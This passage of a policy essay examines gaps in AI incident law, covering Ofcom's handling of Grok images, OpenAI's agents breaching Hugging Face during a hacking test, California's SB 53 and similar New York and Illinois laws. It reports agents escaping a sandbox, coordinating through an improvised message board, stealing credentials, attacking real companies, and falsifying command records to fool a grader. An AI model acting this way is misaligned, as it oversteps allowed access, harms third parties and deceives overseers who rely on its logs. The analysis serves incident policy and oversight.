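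Ofcom also had no quick way to make X switch the feature off. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explained in a letter to a House of Lords committee that Ofcom can seek a court order only while a breach is continuing. Even an interim order requires about as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested a new power that would let Ofcom make companies take interim action in urgent cases without going to court.

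By October Ofcom had narrowed its investigation into X. According to Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), officials had discovered that accounts without age verification could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to restrict. This problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom then set aside the child safety duties, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. As of 14 October, nine months after opening the case, it had not issued even a provisional decision against X. It promised another update before the end of the year.

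### Was existing law enough?

One can argue that the system worked. X announced its main fix within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, long before any fine was possible. Ofcom could investigate the platform where the images spread, the ICO could investigate the developer, and the criminal law covered the people who asked for the images. On this view, Narayan was broadly right in December, and the gap around the standalone app mattered less than it seemed, because much of the harm from an image occurs when other people see it.

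This is a fair defence of how the authorities handled the pictures on X. It is hard to know how much credit the law deserves, since X faced public outrage and a regulator at the same time, but the threat of a large fine presumably helped. The argument is much weaker for harm that happens in private, because public attention can't replace a reporting duty when the public never sees the incident. A chatbot that encourages one person to harm himself over hours of conversation leaves nothing on a public feed for journalists to find, and neither does a fault that a developer discovers in testing.

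The government soon stopped defending the existing rules. In February Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to "shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content, DW reported. On 2 March two ministers conceded that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*).

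### Extending the Act to chatbots

Ministers chose to extend the existing law. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April, lets them amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate certain serious offences. It defines an AI service as an internet service that can generate content with AI, so it no longer matters whether users can share the results or search the web. The regulations can give Ofcom powers to demand information and impose fines, and can cover foreign services with links to the UK.

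The same Act also creates narrower remedies. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, the Act criminalises making or supplying "nudification" tools and requires platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a report.

By December 2026 ministers had not yet used the power over AI services. They had decided to close the gap, and on 8 December they opened a seven-week consultation on how to do it, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). They proposed a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. It could include image, video and audio generators as well as tools that act on a user's behalf, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) from DCMS, the department now responsible for online safety. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone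 AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) adds code generators and mentions possible exemptions. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Until the regulations take effect, Ofcom will be no better able to investigate illegal images from standalone Grok than it was in February 2026.

Extending a law like this has advantages. Ofcom already has investigators, procedures and experience of dealing with foreign companies, so ministers don't need to create a new regulator. Parliament approved the power within about two months of the amendment appearing, whereas the promised frontier AI bill still hasn't arrived after more than two years. The regulations could also cover the design of AI services. Ofcom might then be able to ask xAI what it had tested before releasing an image editor, which would be a significant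 change for a British regulator.

But Ofcom could ask only about illegal content and the listed offences. The power covers design "so far as relating to illegal AI-generated content", and ministers cannot use it to change the Online Safety Act's definition of harm, which covers only physical and psychological harm. The hospital tool that dropped the word "not" could cause physical harm, but the sentence it produced isn't illegal. The change would therefore close much of the gap that Grok exposed but very little of the wider gap for foundation models.

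The new duties would also fall on the provider of a service, which for standalone Grok is xAI, the developer. Many other chatbots run on another company's model, and Ofcom would probably pursue the company running the chatbot rather than the model's developer, much as the MHRA would pursue the seller of a faulty medical device. A model still in training, or one that only the developer's staff use, probably wouldn't count as an internet service.

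The power does allow ministers to impose one reporting duty. They could require AI services to report AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as the Online Safety Act already provides for social networks and search engines. That would be valuable, and it shows that Parliament is willing to make AI companies report some things. But the duty would not oblige a developer to disclose that its model had deceived its testers or broken into another company's computers.

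## The Hugging Face breach: an incident inside a developer's own testing

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 began in training runs that only OpenAI's staff could observe, whereas anyone could see Grok's pictures on X. For a week after the intrusion ended, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew that OpenAI's agents had caused it.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. It also turned off the filters that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks, to measure the models' full capability.

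About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never planned to release it. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were probably impossible, but the agents rarely gave up.

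### Timeline

The main dates come from a technical report by OpenAI, the summary published with it, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

- 12 May: During a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents for it. It left the note in an internal service that supplied agents with software. Other agents found it and began using the service as a message board.
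- 26 May: Agents reached the internet without permission. Some used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online to create files on Hugging Face. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access.
- 26 June: Agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the software service.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue.
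- 4 to 7 July: The agents overloaded the service and it failed. OpenAI opened a security investigation, rebuilt the service and restarted its cyber tests.
- 8 July: Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- 10 July: An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials online and shared them with the others.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.
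- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It didn't know whose model was behind it.
- 19 July: An alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected that activity to the breach at Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report, and outside investigators published theirs.

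In a later reconstruction, Hugging Face found that the agents had spent "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure". It recovered about 17,600 of their actions. The agents ran commands on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private collections of code and took credentials for several internal systems, including the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

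The agents also used other people's accounts. By 28 July, OpenAI (2026) had found four that were part of the same incident, each on a different service. One of the affected companies remains unnamed. Separately, the agents attacked OpenAI itself, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a group of its research computers.

### Who found the breach

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to separate serious security alerts from routine ones. Its staff then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff had to use GLM-5.2 instead, a model they could run on their own computers. They also reported the attack to law enforcement.

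On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that the attacker was its own agents. The alert on 19 July didn't reveal this either, because it concerned OpenAI's systems. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) writes that OpenAI realised it was responsible during this exchange.

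OpenAI's first announcement gave a different impression, stating that the company's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did discover the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but according to the company's fuller account in August, it learned of the breach at Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself. OpenAI might well have discovered that breach anyway, since the stolen credentials were in the agents' files.

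OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing its role in the attack within a day of discovering it. But this is weak evidence that developers will report such incidents voluntarily. Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack and had the address of an OpenAI server in its records, so OpenAI's role would probably have become public anyway.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

The team that saw the message board in late May could have prompted an investigation six weeks before the breach. But the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know about the board or why it mattered. OpenAI has since conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

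The alert of 27 June was more specific. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that responders had traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff nevertheless decided they didn't need to stop the test. The intrusion at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

On 5 July, responders found that the agents had taken control of the software service. The responders treated this mainly as a security flaw, fixed it and restarted the tests two days later. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, and the agents soon made another.

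OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw on 6 July. Software companies have well-established routines for reporting flaws, so JFrog heard within a day of the discovery. No similar routine existed for telling an outside authority that a group of agents had found and used the flaw.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on much of its other work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This seems plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, though it is easier to show that a monitor would have worked when you know what it needed to find.

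### How the outside investigation worked

By 24 July other AI executives were publicly pressing OpenAI for details, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

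The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the records. During the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI added a much broader set on the third visit. The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

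Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and roughly 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. No human told them to attack Hugging Face, but agents gave each other assignments, and a few coordinated hundreds of others.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks, and they could have submitted these for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that a grader would check how they got each flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI wasn't running, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the grader.

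OpenAI's first announcement described the aim as obtaining test solutions. The investigators' explanation is more worrying in one respect, because the agents kept going after they had the answers, when an agent trying only to get answers could have stopped.

Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. A few refused. OpenAI quotes one that noted other agents were breaking into Hugging Face and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't."

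The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. At least 96 transcripts contained false results, produced by a technique that let an agent appear to run one command while running another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, and they seemed intended to deceive the automated grader rather than people. The technique is still a problem for anyone investigating an incident, because a developer's logs may be the only evidence of what its agents did.

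### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the records the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the models, the agents' behaviour and the test. OpenAI had asked for the question about whether the test itself had contributed.

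The agreement excluded several questions that a regulator would probably ask first. The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the intrusion went, or whether OpenAI had responded well. They also did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

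OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and withheld some details of how it trained the main model. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. The investigators spotted no deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have noticed it.

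The investigators also acknowledged that it was difficult to investigate a company that had invited them in. They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and admitted that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI. But an investigator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

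### The questions that remained

Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that in July the public, and possibly some policymakers, still didn't know how worrying the agents' behaviour was, how well OpenAI had prepared, or whether its systems were now safe. The August reports answered some of these questions.

| Question in July | Position after the August reports |
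|---|---|
| How hard was the sandbox to escape, and was it secure enough? | OpenAI described the flaws and accepted that it needed stronger controls. The METR investigation did not cover safeguards. |
| What instructions and incentives did the agents have? | Wijk and colleagues described the instructions, but OpenAI withheld some details of the main model's training. |
| How did the models' safeguards differ from those on public models? | OpenAI listed the missing safeguards. The estimates of how much they would have helped are its own. |
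| How hard was it to stop the agents and limit the damage? | OpenAI listed its steps. A large share of the agents had stopped at once on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. |
| How did OpenAI detect the breach, and how quickly? | It connected the breach to its agents on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began. |
| Had OpenAI seen similar incidents before? | Yes, since May. Why the early warnings did not lead to a stronger response is still unclear. |
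| How quickly did OpenAI tell those affected? | It told Hugging Face on 20 July. On 28 July it was still finding other affected accounts. |
| When and how would testing restart? | Some research had resumed under new controls by 26 August, but OpenAI's largest planned training run of this type was on hold. |
| Was any harm continuing? | OpenAI reported no evidence of wider damage. The METR investigation did not cover the extent of the intrusion. |
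| What was still uncertain about the models' abilities and risks? | Nobody outside OpenAI had tested the main model, or established whether its agents would do worse things in other circumstances. |

Most of the remaining gaps concern decisions by people at OpenAI. Outsiders know much about what hundreds of agents wrote to each other, but much less about who knew of the message board in May or why the staff on call in June thought the test could continue. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report showed little reflection on its decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI had hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its findings and promised to keep reviewing how it responds to such incidents, but under both arrangements OpenAI still decides what it publishes.

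Governments may know more about the breach than the public does. OpenAI notified EU authorities, although Californian officials said the breach fell below their state's reporting threshold. A single notice would probably not have been enough. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities often learn only after a serious event which details they need, so they need powers to investigate as well as to receive reports. The breach supports this, because in July an official could have asked OpenAI about earlier incidents in general but would have had no reason to ask about a message board that agents had built in May.

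### Why no sector regulator was responsible

A sector regulator usually has power over an incident because of the product involved, the company that used it or the victim. None of these gave a sector regulator power over the breach. OpenAI had not released the main model, so no customer had bought it or built it into a medical or financial product. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but the agents in the test ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. The victim, Hugging Face, is a technology company, not a hospital or bank that a health or financial regulator would oversee.

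Data protection is the most likely exception. On 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached its partners' or customers' data. If the agents had taken personal data, a privacy regulator might have questioned OpenAI about it, but it would not have been the regulator's job to decide whether OpenAI could restart its tests.

The police, by contrast, look for someone who has broken the law, and hacking offences usually require intent. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. Even a successful prosecution would not let the police supervise how the company tests its next model.

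If the agents had thought the answers were on a hospital's computers, the hospital might have had to report the attack to a regulator, but it could have described only an intrusion by an unknown attacker. Hugging Face was in that position on 16 July, despite having far more AI expertise than most hospitals. The regulator could have helped the hospital secure its systems without learning that a test at OpenAI had caused the attack. Only OpenAI could have reported the cause, and it would first have had to notice that its test was responsible.

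### Similar events in other developers' records

Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI's announcement. Defense One (2026) reported that the company examined 141,006 test runs dating back to April and found three incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identified the models that had broken into three organisations' systems as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model that Anthropic didn't intend to release widely.

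The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the tests with it, misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. The models were supposed to break into a practice target as an exercise, but they attacked real systems instead. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, two of the victims said they hadn't noticed the attacks, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

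Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a low rate, about one in 47,000, but developers run tests on a very large scale. OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments in July alone involved tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* noted that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such behaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth.

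Anthropic had records of its three incidents, but it recognised the incidents only after another company's breach prompted it to look. A law that makes developers report what they know would therefore miss some incidents unless it also made them search their records. They would also have to keep those records, and GovAI recommends specifying what data they must preserve. It also recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. With these, Hugging Face might have been able to call OpenAI on 13 July, while the agents were still attacking OpenAI's own computers.

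## California's SB 53: the reporting threshold tested against the breach

California already had a law on incidents at frontier developers when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. SB 53, the first US law of its kind, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covered OpenAI, including any models the company never released, but its definition of an incident was very narrow, and the state concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. In the UK, by contrast, no regulator had general power over a developer's tests.

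SB 53 was a compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of experts for a policy report. Wiener then wrote SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into practice. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the new bill "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

### Which companies the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train such a model. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Neither threshold depends on what customers do with the model, so the law avoids the main difficulty that sector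 regulators face. OpenAI is far above the revenue threshold, and its recent models are presumably above the computing threshold.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If a large developer breaks these rules, the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act sets no penalty for a smaller developer that fails to report, which could include a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue.

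### What a developer must report

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changing or stealing them, if this leads to death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this leads to death or bodily injury;
- deception by a frontier model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it.

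SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

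A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to earthquakes and wildfires. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act requires only four things in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. Adding more later is optional. The Act gives the Office no power to demand documents, inspect the model or question staff.

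Members of the public can also report incidents, so anyone who read OpenAI's announcement in July could have submitted a report. The Office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

The reports are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The Office and the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the Office must also give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. Until the first one appears, the public won't know how many incidents developers reported in the law's first year.

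Large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are also confidential. One of them could have alerted California to OpenAI's research model before the breach. But the Act sets no minimum standard for the assessments, and a summary written in June might well have left out the agents' message board, which some of OpenAI's leaders didn't know about.

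### The definition applied to the breach

Three of the four categories require actual harm. The breach is not known to have injured anyone, which rules out the categories on weights and loss of control, even if OpenAI did lose control of its agents. (The part of SB 53 that protects employees has a slightly wider definition, in which the theft of weights also counts if it damages property.)

The breach comes closer to the category for harm from a catastrophic risk but does not meet it. The agents carried out a cyberattack that no human had ordered and evaded their developer's control, so their conduct fits two of the three kinds listed. But Hugging Face lost credentials, some private code and a good deal of staff time, which is far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

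Arnold and Llerena divide the remaining category, deception, into three elements and find room for doubt about each. They wrote in July, before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, and the later evidence affects the first element most.

**Did the agents deceive OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring?** In July the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Arnold and Llerena thought they might simply have used every available means to solve their tasks. The investigators later found that agents had falsified some records of their work and tried to fool a check they believed OpenAI was running. But the false records seemed to be aimed at an automated grader rather than at people, and OpenAI could argue that scoring answers isn't "monitoring". The agents left the sandbox by exploiting software flaws, which got around a control but wasn't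 obviously deception. Even so, the case that they used deceptive techniques is much stronger than it was in July.

The agents' behavior probably occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was running an evaluation, ExploitGym, but it measures hacking skill, not willingness to deceive the developer, and nobody designed it to include an attack on a real company. The agents' first message board is an even clearer case because it appeared during a training run.

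The requirement that the breach demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. An official who wanted a report could point out that hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a live company without instructions. More capable agents that behaved the same way might attack a hospital or a power company. Arnold and Llerena reply that most improvements in a model's abilities make its potential misconduct more dangerous, and that an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. The Act doesn't specify the baseline for measuring the increase, or how large an increase is "material". The breach arguably revealed a greater risk than most people believed AI agents posed in June, but it did not reveal a particular way in which 50 people were likely to die.

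Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that the state had decided the breach fell below the threshold. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after OpenAI, and none of the incidents triggered the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state's reading is defensible, mainly because of the last element, but a reasonable official could have disagreed. It is odd that the state's right to be told about an attack by roughly 700 agents depends on how one reads "materially".

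Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting autonomously when no user had asked it to. An incident would not have had to involve deception or injury to be reportable. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the breach had demonstrably increased the risk, so SB 1047 might not have settled whether the company had to report it, but it would have left less room for dispute.

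The state would have learned very little from a report under SB 53 in any case. OpenAI connected the breach to its agents on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to send the four required items, but it published a fuller account on 21 July.

### Why the trigger is circular

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is to the order of steps the law requires. A developer must decide whether an event involved deception, or revealed a greater risk to the public, before it knows whether to report it. But often it can't tell until someone has investigated, and the report is what would prompt officials to ask those questions.

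On 20 July OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it would have needed to study their transcripts to learn whether the agents had also deceived the company. The outside investigators published their findings about false results on 26 August, three weeks after a report to California would have been due. Even then, nobody had established whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances, which is close to the test in the law's last element.

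The 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, but the reporting duty doesn't require developers to investigate suspicious events. A company that restarts a test after an odd alert, instead of examining the alert carefully, may never discover an incident it would have had to report. The developer also decides alone whether an event qualifies. If it concludes that the event doesn't, the Office hears nothing and can't disagree.

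Any reporting law leaves some decisions to the company. A British organisation that loses personal data has to judge whether the loss is likely to put anyone at risk, but it knows that the data is gone. Under SB 53's deception category, a company has no such fact to start from and has to make two contested judgements.

Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on how much the government or the public is likely to learn about the risks from an event. Good candidates are events that nobody expected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. Theft of a model or loss of control over it would also be a good candidate, even when no harm follows. Some of these terms are vague too, and companies would disagree about what is unexpected. But OpenAI could have applied most of these criteria on 20 July, since agents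 escaping a sandbox and attacking another company is plainly a security failure.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have copied California's definition. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), four days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. The main differences are in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

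| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that it occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General |
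| Maximum penalty, for large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration and 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits; no separate date for incident reports |
| First annual report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

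All three states have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. New York and Illinois also have 72-hour deadlines, which are much shorter than California's, but the more useful change is that the clock can start before the developer is certain. This makes the circularity a little less serious, although the developer must still have reason to believe that the event meets the same four-part definition. If the New York and Illinois laws had been fully in force in July, OpenAI could have made the same argument for not reporting.

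New York's law is also limited to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It would not cover a research model that a company trains and tests entirely elsewhere and never releases.

New York's greatest advantage is that officials can add to the rules. Its new office can consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, including more information after an incident. It could demand much more than a short statement, and perhaps reports of other kinds of event. California's Office can make regulations only to accept equivalent federal rules in place of the state's, so lowering the threshold for incidents would take a new law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of frontier models and their developers.

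The states also differ on what officials can share. New York expressly allows its office to share summaries of risk from internal use with other government bodies. The equivalent passages in the California and Illinois laws mention incident reports but not these summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because the summaries may contain the information most important to national security, and a state agency may lack the expertise to act on it.

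Illinois also requires independent audits, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that no other state had done so. From 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether a large developer is following its safety framework, which has to cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor with access to internal records might notice an alert like the one OpenAI's on-call staff received on 27 June, but this could be many months later, and the audit would largely test the company against a framework it wrote itself.

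### The case for a high threshold

A low threshold could overwhelm the people who read the reports, because models often misbehave in tests. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model was supposed to update a web app and instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If developers had to report every such case, an emergency agency would receive thousands of reports and could easily miss the important ones.

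Companies would bear costs too. The California Legislature wanted to alert officials to serious risks without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Supporters of the law also value its restraint. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California's approach as gathering evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start when AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A modest law also made political sense, because Newsom had already vetoed one ambitious bill and a strict bill that failed would have produced no information.

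The best argument against a broad duty to report deception is that it would fall hardest on the most careful companies. Developers that try to elicit deception from their own models will find more of it than those that don't, and a duty to report it might lead some of them to look less closely. SB 53 sensibly exempts tests designed to elicit deception, and any wider definition should probably keep a similar exemption.

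These are good reasons not to make every deception reportable. They are weaker reasons to exclude attacks on real companies, which are easy to recognise and, judging by Anthropic's search of its own test runs, rare. A high threshold also may not save much money, because the report is only a date and a few paragraphs, and lawyers would probably take longer to decide whether an event satisfies every part of the deception category than to write the report. Arnold and Llerena suggest wide categories for brief reports and narrow ones for more burdensome disclosures.

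### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California on 21 August 2026 to strengthen it. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as wanting the framework to "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect their systems better throughout development.

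OpenAI's narrow definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. As a reporting trigger, this would be easier to apply than the law's current wording, because a company would not have to decide what its agents intended or how likely a catastrophe had become. It would clearly cover the breach of Hugging Face, and the word "could" would bring in some near misses. But it would leave out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research computers, since no other organisation was involved. The message board of May might not count either, although it was one of the most useful warnings.

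The request may also serve OpenAI's commercial interests. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Darren Kimura, a chief executive in the industry, thinks competitors may struggle to absorb the costs. OpenAI says its new safeguards have required "substantial engineering work" and delayed research. Cost is a fair concern about compulsory security measures, but a much weaker objection to a duty to report, which costs little until something goes wrong.

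Arnold and Llerena would go further than OpenAI. They want officials to have limited power to adjust the reporting rules, because some kinds of event will matter less once they are understood and new kinds will appear. They also want regular reports on the most capable unreleased models. SB 53's summaries of internal-use risk are a start, but Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty depends on a company having made an assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. Minimum requirements would help. Companies could also combine and anonymise some of their findings, so that those that test most thoroughly don't look the most dangerous. After an incident, a brief notice might be enough until the company has dealt with the immediate problem and can file a full report.

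More reports would make it more important to decide which to read first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, includes the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's management of AI risk for years. It also says the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, one of the writers, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

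SB 53 requires the Office to review reports from developers but lets it ignore those from everyone else. Who sent a report is a poor guide to how serious the incident is. Hugging Face knew it was under attack a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. It would make more sense for the Office to look first at whether an attack might still be under way and whether other companies could be affected, whoever sent the report.

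California has responded to the summer's incidents but has not yet changed the definition. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The legislative session closed with the governor's signing deadline of 30 September (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026), apparently without any amendment to SB 53's threshold. By December, less than a year after the law took effect, lawmakers wanted to review it (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026). Even if they lower the threshold, New York and Illinois have the same definition in their own statutes and would have to amend it separately.

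## The EU AI Act: a regulator with powers and the limits of its reporting duty

Unlike California, the European Union has a regulator, the AI Office, that can question a frontier developer and examine its models, including those that American companies offer in Europe. In 2026 OpenAI reported at least two incidents to the office: the breach of Hugging Face and its own agents' takeover of a German wiki. It is hard to say whether the law required OpenAI to report either.

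### What the AI Office can demand

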